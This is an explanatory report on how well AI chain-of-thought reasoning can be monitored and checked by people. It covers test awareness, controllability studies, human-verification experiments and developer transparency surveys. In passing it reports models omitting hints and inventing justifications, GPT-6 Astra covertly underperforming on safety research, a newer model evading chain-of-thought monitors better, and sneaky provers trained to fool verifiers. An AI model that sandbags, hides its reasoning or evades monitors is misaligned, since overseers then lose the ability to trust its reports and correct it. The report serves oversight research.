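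All these results come from tests, and a model may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. In November 2026, OpenAI checked how often six models wrote down such a suspicion, according to *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame. Depending on the model, the suspicion appeared in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the sessions OpenAI analysed from real use of Codex, its programming tool. These figures leave out any suspicions the models didn't write down. The difference is a reason to be cautious about applying test scores to ordinary use, though it doesn't show whether monitors would do better or worse there.

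### The price of readable reasoning

A model that is easier to monitor can cost more to run. To measure this, OpenAI trained a family of models using amounts of pretraining computing power that varied about a hundredfold. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. After pretraining, all the models went through reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and programming problems. The researchers ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared the monitorability of models that did equally well on standard tests.

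In the experiment, a smaller model that reasoned for longer could generally match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. This wasn't obvious in advance. A larger model does more computation per token, so it can do more of its reasoning in activations, but a smaller model may be worse at using its chain of thought, which could make the text less informative.

A more readable model can need more computation even if it is smaller. The computation needed to write a text is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters needs 1,000 tokens of reasoning for a task and a more readable model with 20 billion parameters needs 8,000. Multiplying billions of parameters by tokens gives 100,000 for the large model and 160,000 for the small one, so the small one takes 60% more computation. The customer would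 probably wait longer too, because the small model would take twice as long even if it wrote four times as fast.

OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for both the extra computation and a small loss of capability, since a developer with the same computing budget could get slightly better results by letting the large model reason for longer.

The finding is evidence that less readable reasoning can take less computation, even without looping or continuous thoughts, if a developer trains a larger standard transformer and has it write less. But the size of the saving is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized model fitted the trend poorly, perhaps by chance. The researchers also tested capability on the same kinds of problems they had used in training, so the trade-off could differ for unfamiliar work.

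Customers billed for reasoning tokens may pay the tax without getting the benefit. If the developer withholds the raw text, only the developer and the evaluators it chooses can use the extra text for monitoring.

### What models leave out of their reasoning

A monitor can find a model's reasons in its chain of thought only if the model wrote them down. Anthropic tested this in April 2025 by adding hints to test questions. A hint might claim, for example, that an expert favours answer C. When a hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. Exame reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used in 25% of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded the models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often made up justifications for these answers and didn't mention the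 hints.

Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava challenged this way of counting in a paper published at the ACL conference in July 2026. They showed that a hint can influence the steps a model writes even if the model never names the hint. They also applied other measures of faithfulness, which is how well written reasoning reflects what influenced the answer. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed the hint test were faithful by these measures. If the same were true of a model that mentioned 25% of its hints, more than half of the remaining 75% would also count as faithful, raising the total to over 62%.

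Their objection weakens the claim that the written steps have little to do with the answer, but it is less reassuring for monitoring. Suppose a hint points to C, and the model writes three plausible steps that lead to C. The hint shaped those steps, so they might count as faithful, but a monitor that reads them still can't detect the hint.

Guan and colleagues argue, by contrast, that a monitor doesn't always need a complete record. A model may leave out the fact that 2 × 2 = 4 while writing out a long multiplication, but a monitor that knows this fact can still follow the reasoning. OpenAI therefore cares about faithfulness only as far as it affects monitoring. By that standard, omitting a hint, unlike omitting a multiplication fact, matters a great deal if the monitor has to find out why the model changed its answer.

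Outside such tests, OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra sometimes underperformed on safety research, usually with no obvious decision to do so in its chain of thought and no warning from OpenAI's monitors, according to a statement quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

These omissions are consistent with OpenAI's finding that reasoning helps monitors, but they make it unsafe to treat a chain of thought with no signs of misconduct as proof that a model did nothing wrong.

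### A monitor that missed more when it read more

In a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, a monitor missed more violations when it was given the monitored model's reasoning. Exame reports the result from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra. The Institute used GPT-6.2 Astra to monitor its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in a security simulation. The monitor missed 19% of GPT-6 Astra's violations when it received only the record of actions, and 51% when it also received the full chain of thought.

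The system card doesn't state how many records the comparison used, so the precision of the 32-point difference is unclear. If the two groups were independent, 20 violations in each condition would give a 95% interval of about 4 to 60 points, and 200 in each would give about 23 to 41. Both intervals are above zero, but the first is too wide to show whether the effect is small or very large.

The miss rates also don't measure false alarms. A monitor that reads the reasoning may catch fewer violations but also wrongly flag fewer harmless records. The g-mean² score accounts for both by multiplying the true positive rate by the true negative rate. The true positive rate fell from 0.81 without the reasoning to 0.49 with it, so the monitor with the reasoning could score at most 0.49, even if it never raised a false alarm. The monitor without the reasoning would score lower than that only if its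 true negative rate were below 0.49 / 0.81, or about 0.60, which means that it wrongly flagged about 40% or more of the harmless records.

OpenAI doesn't explain why the monitor got worse. One possibility is that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning contained plausible justifications that the monitor accepted. The Institute warns that failures can be correlated because models from the same family may have similar blind spots. Here, the shared weakness would have to concern the reasoning in particular, such as a tendency to find the same excuses convincing, since the same monitor caught 81% of violations from the actions alone. An evaluator could investigate by repeating the test with monitors from other companies, but OpenAI had temporarily asked the Institute to process full reasoning only with OpenAI's models.

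An evaluator could also avoid the problem by running two monitors separately, one on the actions and one on the actions and reasoning together, and investigating any case that either flags. With the same judgements as in the Institute's test, the pair would miss at most 19% of violations, because the action monitor alone would catch 81%. If the two monitors' misses were independent, the pair would miss only 0.19 × 0.51, or about 10%. But the pair would raise at least as many false alarms as either monitor alone.

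The Institute's result covers one pair of models in one simulation. It refutes the assumption that more access always produces better monitoring, but it doesn't overturn OpenAI's finding across 24 environments that seeing a model's reasoning usually helps monitors. Evaluators need to test how their monitors use raw reasoning before relying on it.

### Low control in March 2026

Chains of thought could also become less reliable for monitoring if models learned to control what they write in them. OpenAI tested this ability in March 2026 with CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined a problem from an existing test with an instruction about how to write the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. A model's CoT controllability score is the share of its reasoning traces that followed the instruction.

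Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* lists the 13 models in the study: five from OpenAI's commercial range, three Claude models and five open-weight models. OpenAI reports scores from 0.1% to 15.4% for current frontier models. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a higher maximum, 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The maximums may differ because OpenAI didn't count Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about a year old, as current.

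The models were much better at controlling their final answers, with scores of 37.8% to 69.3%. They also seemed to understand the task. In one case, GPT-5.2 was told to avoid the word "XOR", used it several times, noticed the mistake in its reasoning, and then used it four more times.

Controllability was somewhat higher in larger open-weight models. It fell when models reasoned for longer, and it fell more than tenfold as researchers trained a version of OLMo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, with reinforcement learning on mathematics. Models scored slightly higher when told they were being monitored or evaluated, and METR (2026) found that further training could also raise controllability.

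OpenAI measured obedience because deliberate concealment is hard to measure. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*, a post about the same study, notes that current models seem to have no reason to evade monitors. If researchers gave a model a reason, it might still fail to evade them because it was unreliable or because it honestly reported what it was doing. A low score on such a test could therefore reflect good behaviour rather than a lack of ability. Telling a model to avoid a word removes most of that ambiguity, but it tests a much simpler skill than hiding a plan.

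OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring at the time, but admitted that it didn't know why controllability scores were low or whether they would stay low. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that on reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, the score rose from 1.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Thinking to 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra.

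### What makes models harder to monitor

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) is a less optimistic study of how monitorability changes as developers build a model. It examines four influences through two indirect measures, chain-of-thought (CoT) controllability and no-CoT capability, which is how hard a task a model can solve without writing any reasoning. The results matter to OpenAI's safety claims because the company calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use.

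| Influence | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Lower perplexity of the base model | Better reasoning without a chain of thought |
| Some changes of architecture | Better reasoning without a chain of thought |
| Reinforcement learning | Can increase CoT controllability |
| Model-generated training data | Can increase CoT controllability |

A base model is a model that has finished pretraining but hasn't yet learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning. Perplexity measures how badly it predicts text:

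perplexity = exp(−(1/*T*) Σ log *p*ₜ)

*T* is the number of tokens in a test text, and *p*ₜ is the probability the model gave to the correct token at position *t*. If a model gave every correct token a probability of one eighth, its perplexity would be 8, the same as if it guessed among eight equally likely tokens. Researchers compared looped and standard models by their loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity.

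The perplexity result links the loss of readable reasoning to ordinary progress. Developers try to lower perplexity in every new base model, because better prediction generally makes the finished model more capable. The same improvement lets the model do more reasoning without writing it down. A developer who kept a standard architecture and did not intend to hide anything could therefore still end up with a model whose reasoning is harder to monitor.

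Developers can avoid the effect of architecture more easily, since they can check a design's opaque serial depth before training and choose a shallower one. Giving up better pretraining would be a much larger sacrifice.

The result for reinforcement learning seems to contradict the March study, in which the same kind of training sharply reduced OLMo's controllability, but both could be right. OLMo's training rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems, so it did not reward following instructions about style. Training on a wider range of tasks might reward following instructions, and the effect might extend from the model's answers to its reasoning. If this explanation is correct, it suggests that developers should consider what each training task rewards as well as how much reinforcement learning they do.

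OpenAI's December 2025 experiments had found that reinforcement learning didn't materially reduce monitorability in two of its frontier training runs, and that monitorability rose early in training. Those experiments measured how well monitors performed, whereas the November study measured how well models could control their reasoning. A model may get better at controlling its reasoning without using that control against a monitor, so monitors could continue to perform well.

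Model-generated data (training text written by other models) might increase controllability because it includes examples of reasoning written to specification, though this too is a guess. If it is right, one developer's training choices could affect another developer's model, since companies can train on text from each other's models.

### Why the measures are imperfect

OpenAI calls no-CoT capability and CoT controllability "imperfect proxies" because neither measures monitorability itself. No-CoT capability shows what a model could do without writing out its reasoning, but a model may write it out even when it doesn't need to. If a new model could solve five-step problems without a chain of thought and the old one could solve only three-step problems, both would still need to write out their reasoning for a 20-step plan. Monitors would lose access to the reasoning only on tasks of four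 or five steps, and only when the new model didn't write it down.

A model with a high degree of control over its reasoning won't necessarily mislead anyone. In some tests, models with more control were no better at evading monitors, according to Inc. Russia, a business publication that covered the study. But OpenAI acknowledges in its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that the model evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests.

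A model's reasoning can be incomplete even when its controllability is low. DeepSeek R1 had the lowest controllability score in the March study, 0.1%, yet in Anthropic's hint experiment it left out 61% of the hints that had changed its answers. R1 could hardly have hidden them deliberately with so little control over its reasoning. Models can apparently omit important influences without any deliberate control, so a developer that reports only a low controllability score has ruled out just one way for monitoring to fail.

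Despite these weaknesses, OpenAI believes the two measures together indicate that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. The combination is stronger evidence than either measure alone because if a model needs to write less, its text covers less of what it does, and if it also has more control over that text, a monitor has less reason to trust what remains. But this forecast rests on indirect evidence. A direct test would have to track g-mean² across several generations of models, using the same tasks and monitor.

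Outsiders can run such a test only on models whose full chain of thought they can read. In April 2026, Guan and colleagues released most of OpenAI's evaluation datasets and the code for calculating g-mean², leaving out evaluations that rely on private or restricted data. Anyone can use them on an open-weight model, but for a commercial model that returns only summaries, outside researchers must rely on the scores in the developer's system card. OpenAI has added such scores to its cards for o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and says it will keep publishing them for new frontier reasoning models as long as chain-of-thought monitoring remains an important part of its safety strategy.

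## Experiments with human checkers

A person may need half an hour to read a long chain of thought that a program can read in seconds, but people still have to decide whether to rely on a model's answer. Researchers have tested whether seeing more of the reasoning helps people decide well, with mixed results. People find more errors when they can check the steps quickly, but an explanation they can't check may only make them more willing to agree.

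### Earlier work on simpler systems

Researchers first studied this question with systems much simpler than today's language models. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) varied how many inputs a predictive model used and whether people could see its internals. It measured whether people could work out what the model would predict, how far they departed from its predictions, and whether they noticed its errors. Seeing the model's internals did not help people correct its mistakes.

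In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues gave people tasks from three datasets, along with advice from an AI system about as accurate as they were. People did better with the advice than without it, but adding explanations did not improve their performance further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

According to Bansal and colleagues, earlier studies found benefits from explanations only where the AI system alone outperformed both the person and the team. In that situation, persuasion can be mistaken for better checking. If a person is right 70% of the time and the system 90%, an explanation that persuades the person to accept every answer raises their accuracy to 90%, although they catch none of the system's errors.

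*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) found, more encouragingly, that explanations reduced overreliance (accepting the AI's wrong answers) when they made checking easier.

### The cost of checking

Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) offers a simple theory to explain these conflicting results. They argue that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and that spelling out the reasoning doesn't guarantee this. They also think most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. Other answers are easy to verify without an explanation. Anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 = 8,633 by multiplying, though finding those two factors takes longer.

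On this account, a trace helps when checking it takes less effort than solving the task. Suppose an accountant asks a model for a figure that she could work out herself in 20 minutes. The model is wrong 20% of the time, and each wrong figure she accepts takes her 120 minutes to repair. She could read the 6,000-word raw trace in 30 minutes, at 200 words a minute, or check a short derivation in six minutes. Either would let her catch 80% of the errors. A summary takes four minutes to check but leaves out so many steps that she would catch only 20%. Whenever she catches an error, she does the calculation herself.

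| What the accountant does | Minutes spent checking or solving | Errors caught | Average total cost in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the answer | 0 | 0% | 24 |
| Solves the task herself | 20 | 100% | 20 |
| Checks the raw trace | 30 | 80% | 38 |
| Checks the short derivation | 6 | 80% | 14 |
| Reads the summary | 4 | 20% | 24 |

The general formula for checking is:

average cost = *c* + *p*[*dS* + (1 − *d*)*L*]

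Here *c* is the time spent checking, *p* the model's error rate, *d* the share of errors the check catches, *S* the time needed to solve the task, and *L* the time lost by accepting a wrong answer. For the short derivation, the formula gives 6 + 0.2 × (0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 120) = 14 minutes. It leaves out false alarms, which would add to the time spent checking.

In this example, reading the raw trace takes longer than doing the work from scratch. Reading the summary is no better than accepting the answer unchecked, and it does harm if it reassures the accountant enough that she skips her own calculation. Because her checks miss some errors, a check is worth doing only if it takes much less time than solving the task. A check that caught errors at the same rate as the short derivation would have to take under 12 minutes.

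If the model's error rate fell to 5%, accepting everything would take the accountant six minutes on average, and checking the derivation would take eight. She would have good reason to stop checking, so overreliance isn't always carelessness. But the calculation includes only her own time. If a wrong figure mainly harms her client, she may check less than the client would want.

### Raw traces, summaries and answers alone

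*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared the kinds of reasoning text that developers publish or withhold. High school graduates each judged DeepSeek R1's answers to eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. They knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. DeepSeek R1 had answered half of the problems correctly, and participants earned a 25-cent bonus for each correct judgment.

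The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answers. The other four groups also saw, respectively, R1's raw trace, a summary of the trace by another model, an argument that the answer was right, and arguments for and against it. A separate model wrote the arguments after R1 had answered.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements that were correct |
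|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that raw traces persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but their numbers don't fully support this. People who saw the raw trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and almost exactly the same share of wrong ones. Their overall accuracy equalled that of the group that saw two-sided arguments. People who saw the summary also accepted slightly more right answers and slightly fewer wrong ones than people who saw only the answer. Only the one-sided argument led people to accept more wrong answers than they did with no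 explanation.

The study is too small to rank the conditions with confidence. Each group made about 200 judgements. If the judgements are independent, the 95% interval for the raw trace's gain in accuracy over the answer alone is roughly −3 to 16 percentage points, so the trace may have helped a good deal or not at all. The gap of about four points in accuracy between the trace and the summary is even less certain.

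The effect of a trace also seemed to depend on what participants already knew. Before each problem, they said whether they knew the answer, might be able to solve the problem with more time, or could not solve it. Those who said they knew the answer judged 80.0% of cases correctly when they saw only the model's answer, and 63.6% when they also saw the raw trace. Among those who said they could not solve the problem, accuracy was 46.7% with the answer alone and 58.9% with the trace. These subgroups are small, but the pattern fits the explanation based on the effort of checking. People who know the answer need only compare it with the model's, so a long trace gives them more to read and may make them doubt themselves.

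People were poor judges of which traces had helped them. They rated the raw trace as helpful for understanding how the model reached its answer in 56.5% of cases. In those cases they accepted 86.7% of the answers, but only 55.8% of their judgements were correct. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% of the answers, and 66.7% of their judgements were correct. Most of the answers with traces they found unhelpful were wrong, so an unhelpful trace was a useful warning.

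Other research on language models also found that explanations encourage agreement. In a small first study for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 16 people each did three tasks with ChatGPT. When ChatGPT was wrong, their final answers agreed with it in nine cases and disagreed in four. Asking it follow-up questions didn't noticeably improve their accuracy. According to Palod and colleagues' summary of the paper's main findings, explanations increased people's reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies reduced their reliance on wrong ones.

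In a study in *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions that required them to evaluate trust, with and without a language model's explanations. The explanations raised their accuracy by 28.97% and their confidence by 24.73%. This is evidence that explanations can help, but average accuracy also rises when people follow a model that is usually right. To rule that out, researchers have to report separately how people respond to the model's right and wrong answers, as Palod and colleagues did.

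### Missing steps and confident language

People also miss some kinds of reasoning errors far more often than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 online workers an image, a moral scenario, and a model's reasoning and verdict. The researchers left some chains of reasoning intact and, in others, removed an important step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. They asked each person whether the reasoning contained an error, and then how far they agreed with the verdict and trusted the system.

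| Reasoning shown | People who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict (1 to 7) | Trust in the system (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Step removed | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction added | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Detail invented | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

About 15% of people reported an error even in intact reasoning, so the figure for missing steps probably includes some false alarms. Missing steps barely reduced agreement, and they were also the most common fault the researchers found in ordinary reasoning from six models that can interpret images.

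Confident wording, such as "without doubt", reduced the odds that people would report an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording. Someone with a 50% chance of reporting an error with neutral wording would have had about a 38% chance with confident wording. The wording hardly changed how much people agreed with the verdict or said they trusted the system, so a survey of trust would have missed the effect.

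These results are a particular problem for summaries. A summary leaves out steps by design, so without the raw trace, readers can't tell whether a missing step is absent from the reasoning or only from the summary. If the model that writes the summary also removes hesitation and false starts, readers lose those warning signs too.

### Layout and extra structure

A developer can make the same reasoning easier to check without revealing more of it. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned students at two American universities to one of four layouts and analysed results from 125. Each student reviewed solutions to ten school mathematics problems. One group read ordinary text. The other three groups could step through highlighted text, lines of simplified computer code, or a diagram that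 linked each intermediate value to the next.

Students who read plain text judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly, compared with 80.6% for highlighted text, 82.5% for code and 85.6% for the diagram. These scores are hard to interpret because nine of the ten solutions contained an error. A student who marked every solution as incorrect without reading it would have scored 90%, higher than any group's average.

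The researchers also asked students to identify the faulty step, which is a better test of checking. Students found it 66.1% of the time in plain text and 85.2% in the diagram. They averaged 64.7 seconds on each plain-text solution and 57.9 seconds on each diagram, but the differences in time between pairs of layouts weren't statistically significant. The paper reports the same test statistic for accuracy, error location and time, which is probably a copying mistake, so its significance tests deserve some caution.

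Adding structure can also make reasoning harder to check. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) asked 50 participants to look for errors in reasoning that GPT-5 had written in six formats. The problems involved school mathematics, logic or combining several facts. The researchers had inserted a single error into some of the traces.

| Format | Participants who preferred it | False alarms on correct traces | Inserted errors located |
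|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain steps | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Most common result of several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan followed by solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller questions | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template applied to the problem | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

Participants liked plans best but checked plain steps most accurately. They most often said that the series of smaller questions made errors easy to locate, but that format produced the most false alarms. The percentages are rough because each participant looked for errors in only one problem, shown in all six formats. Each figure for false alarms or located errors is therefore based on at most 50 judgements, and participants may have carried over what they learned from one version to the next.

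The two studies' findings on whether structure helps appear to conflict, possibly because the formats they tested took different amounts of effort to check. Zhou and colleagues kept the same steps and made each one easier to trace, for example by giving a quantity the same colour wherever it appeared. The plans and templates that Lim and colleagues tested gave readers extra text to connect with the solution.

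### Training models to write checkable solutions

Training can also change how easily people can check a model's work. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems, rewarding it only for correct answers. The model became much better at the problems, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct.

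Human contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution. Before this training, they could reliably tell right solutions from wrong ones, but they became slower and less accurate as it progressed. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve, which are the ones where checking is most important. According to OpenAI, the contractors made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones.

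To make solutions easier to check, Kirchner and colleagues trained two models against each other:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. A larger model, the prover, learns to play two roles. In its helpful role, it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In its sneaky role, it earns rewards for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.
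3. The researchers add the prover's new solutions to the training data, train the verifier again, and repeat the process.

The small verifier stands in for a person who is less capable than the model they are checking. A good verifier has to accept correct solutions and reject incorrect ones, including those another model has written to deceive it. The method worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining computation. Training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, and the prover became accurate but hard to understand when the two had equal computation.

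As training went on, contractors judged the helpful solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as those from the untrained prover, and many more of them were correct. Contractors became worse at spotting errors in sneaky solutions, but this result comes from a pilot study that the researchers say may have been flawed.

The helpful prover still solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness. The researchers call this loss a legibility tax, and OpenAI later measured a similar loss for reasoning that is easier to monitor. The researchers suspect their figure may be too pessimistic because they trained the prover's working text itself to be legible. A developer could instead let one model reason without that constraint and train another to turn the result into a clear solution.

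*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) describes a similar experiment, in which the researchers left the model that solved the problems unchanged and trained a translator to rewrite its solutions. The rewritten solutions seemed easier to check, with no loss of accuracy. However, the paper leaves tests with people to future work, so it doesn't replicate the earlier result with contractors.

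### What people need and what only reassures them

A clear derivation can be enough for a person to check whether an answer is correct, without the raw trace. This works even if another model wrote the derivation afterwards, because the reader can still check each calculation. Kirchner and colleagues define legibility by whether a reader can verify the solution, not by whether it shows how the model found it. A developer could provide such a derivation while withholding the raw reasoning, and even a model that reasoned entirely in activations could supply one.

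In OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), people found flaws in summaries much more often when they could read a model's critique. The two-sided arguments in the exam study may have helped in a similar way, by giving people specific objections to consider. Sources also help because a reader can look them up.

People may also be able to verify an answer by questioning the model. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) draws on a branch of computer science in which a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover before deciding whether to accept its claim. The theory is promising for overseers who can't see a model's internals, but the paper acknowledges that a person may misjudge the result of a check and that an honest model may fail to answer a fair question adequately. Follow-up questions failed in the small ChatGPT study, which suggests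 that ordinary conversation is a poor substitute for a carefully designed procedure.

Confident wording and one-sided arguments mostly reassure people. Participants in the exam study rated the one-sided argument as helpful for understanding how the model reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the raw trace, even though a different model had written the argument without seeing the trace. Customer satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that a developer's explanations are good enough. To assess the explanations, a regulator would have to include wrong answers and count how many of them people caught.

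Knowing a model's parameter count or architecture does little to help someone check a particular answer. Published error rates are more useful because they help people decide when checking is worth the effort. The accountant should check the short derivation if the model is wrong 20% of the time, but not if it is wrong 5% of the time. She can't make that choice well if the developer withholds its test results.

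Access to the raw trace matters more when an overseer wants to know why a model gave an answer, such as whether it followed a hint or meant to mislead. A derivation written afterwards can't settle that, and even the raw trace may omit what drove the answer. To reduce reading time, an overseer could have an automated monitor select suspicious passages for a person to read. If the monitor selected 300 words of the accountant's 6,000-word trace, the person would need about 90 seconds instead of half an hour. The developer would still have to give the monitor the full trace.

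## Surveys of what developers publish, and the disclosure laws

Outsiders can use a model's error rates or training details only if its developer publishes them. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, the most detailed survey of these disclosures, scores companies on how much they publish about their flagship models. The average score fell by 17 points in 2025, mostly because the set of companies covered changed. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require some disclosure, much of it to regulators rather than the public.

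### How the index works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, which are yes-or-no questions such as whether the company discloses how much computing power its final training run took. Each yes is worth one point. Of these indicators, 34 concern the resources that go into a model, including data, computing power and labour. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its architecture and test results, and 36 concern what happens after release, such as how many people use the model and how the company enforces its rules.

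The researchers arrived at the scores as follows:

1. They asked 23 companies to report on every indicator, and seven agreed.
2. They chose six more companies and collected public information about them, partly with an AI agent.
3. Two researchers scored each indicator separately. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion.
4. Companies could object to their scores or supply more information, which raised the final scores by 9.7 points on average.

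A score therefore depends partly on how much effort a company puts into the survey. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, compared with 25 for the others. On six indicators where only a public document or product counts, such as open weights or a log of changes, the averages were much closer, at 4.6 and 3.5 points. The companies that didn't write reports seem to be less open, but probably by less than their total scores suggest.

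Many of the indicators have little to do with model internals. All 13 companies got a point for publishing their terms of use, for example. Only one indicator covers reasoning text, and it measures whether users can see the tokens a model generates before its answer. The index also measures how much developers withhold, not how legible a model's computation is, so a developer could score very well by documenting every detail of a model that reasons entirely in activations.

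### The fall in 2025

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.7 in 2025. IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

The earlier rise was partly due to a change of method. In 2023 the researchers relied on what companies had already published. In 2024 they asked companies to write reports, and companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. The public learned more largely because the researchers had asked. In 2025, 30% of the companies they contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website.

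About half of the fall in 2025 came from adding four companies: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI. They averaged 21.5 points, compared with 49.2 for the nine companies that had also been in the 2024 edition, and so lowered the overall average by 8.5 points. The nine returning companies' scores fell by five or six points on average. The remaining three points or so came from the absence of companies that had scored above average in 2024.

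Even the fall of five or six points is hard to interpret because the researchers changed most of the indicators. Only nine stayed the same, while 36 were modified and 55 were new. Some became stricter. A company could once get a point for any clear description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by four of the researchers, mentions the new criteria as a caveat.

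The average also hides large differences between companies. IBM's score rose by 31 points, and that of Writer, which sells AI models to businesses, rose by 16. Mistral fell by 37, Meta by 29 and OpenAI by 14, and the other four companies each fell by less than ten. Mistral fell partly because its flagship model changed from one with open weights in 2024 to one without them in 2025.

The best evidence that some companies became more secretive is that they left out facts in 2025 that they had disclosed in 2024, because these omissions don't depend on the scoring rules. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, had reported training on 1.2 trillion tokens, but gave no figure for its next flagship model. Meta had reported using 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips. For Llama 4 it gave the type of chip and total hours of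 use, but not the number of chips, and it published no technical report.

With so many new indicators, nobody can reliably rank the subject areas by how far their scores fell. In 2025, companies disclosed least about the size and composition of their training data, averaging 15% of the available points. They averaged 25% for how people use their models, 26% for computing power, 29% for the models' impact and 31% for how they acquired their data. The table shows the results for the areas closest to model internals.

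| Company | Weights | Total score | Data acquisition | Data properties | Computing power | Model information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Open | 95 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Writer | Closed | 72 | 58% | 40% | 100% | 75% |
| AI21 Labs | Open | 66 | 92% | 0% | 22% | 75% |
| Anthropic | Closed | 46 | 25% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Google | Closed | 41 | 33% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| OpenAI | Closed | 35 | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
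| DeepSeek | Open | 32 | 17% | 20% | 44% | 75% |
| Meta | Open | 31 | 33% | 20% | 22% | 75% |
| Alibaba | Open | 26 | 17% | 20% | 11% | 75% |
| xAI | Closed | 14 | 0% | 0% | 11% | 0% |

Total scores can be misleading for anyone interested mainly in model internals. OpenAI scored higher overall than DeepSeek because it disclosed more about risks, safety measures and monitoring after release, although DeepSeek disclosed more in all four areas in the table.

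There doesn't seem to be a 2026 edition yet. The paper on the 2025 edition appeared in a journal as Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026), so citations with that date refer to the 2025 scores.

### The most capable models

Stanford's annual AI Index, a separate project, found in 2026 that the most capable models had become the least transparent. According to the report's chapter *Research and Development* (Stanford HAI, 2026), developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training time of several of their most resource-intensive systems. Of 95 notable models released in 2025, 80 came without training code and only four were fully open source, according to Fudan University's summary of the report.

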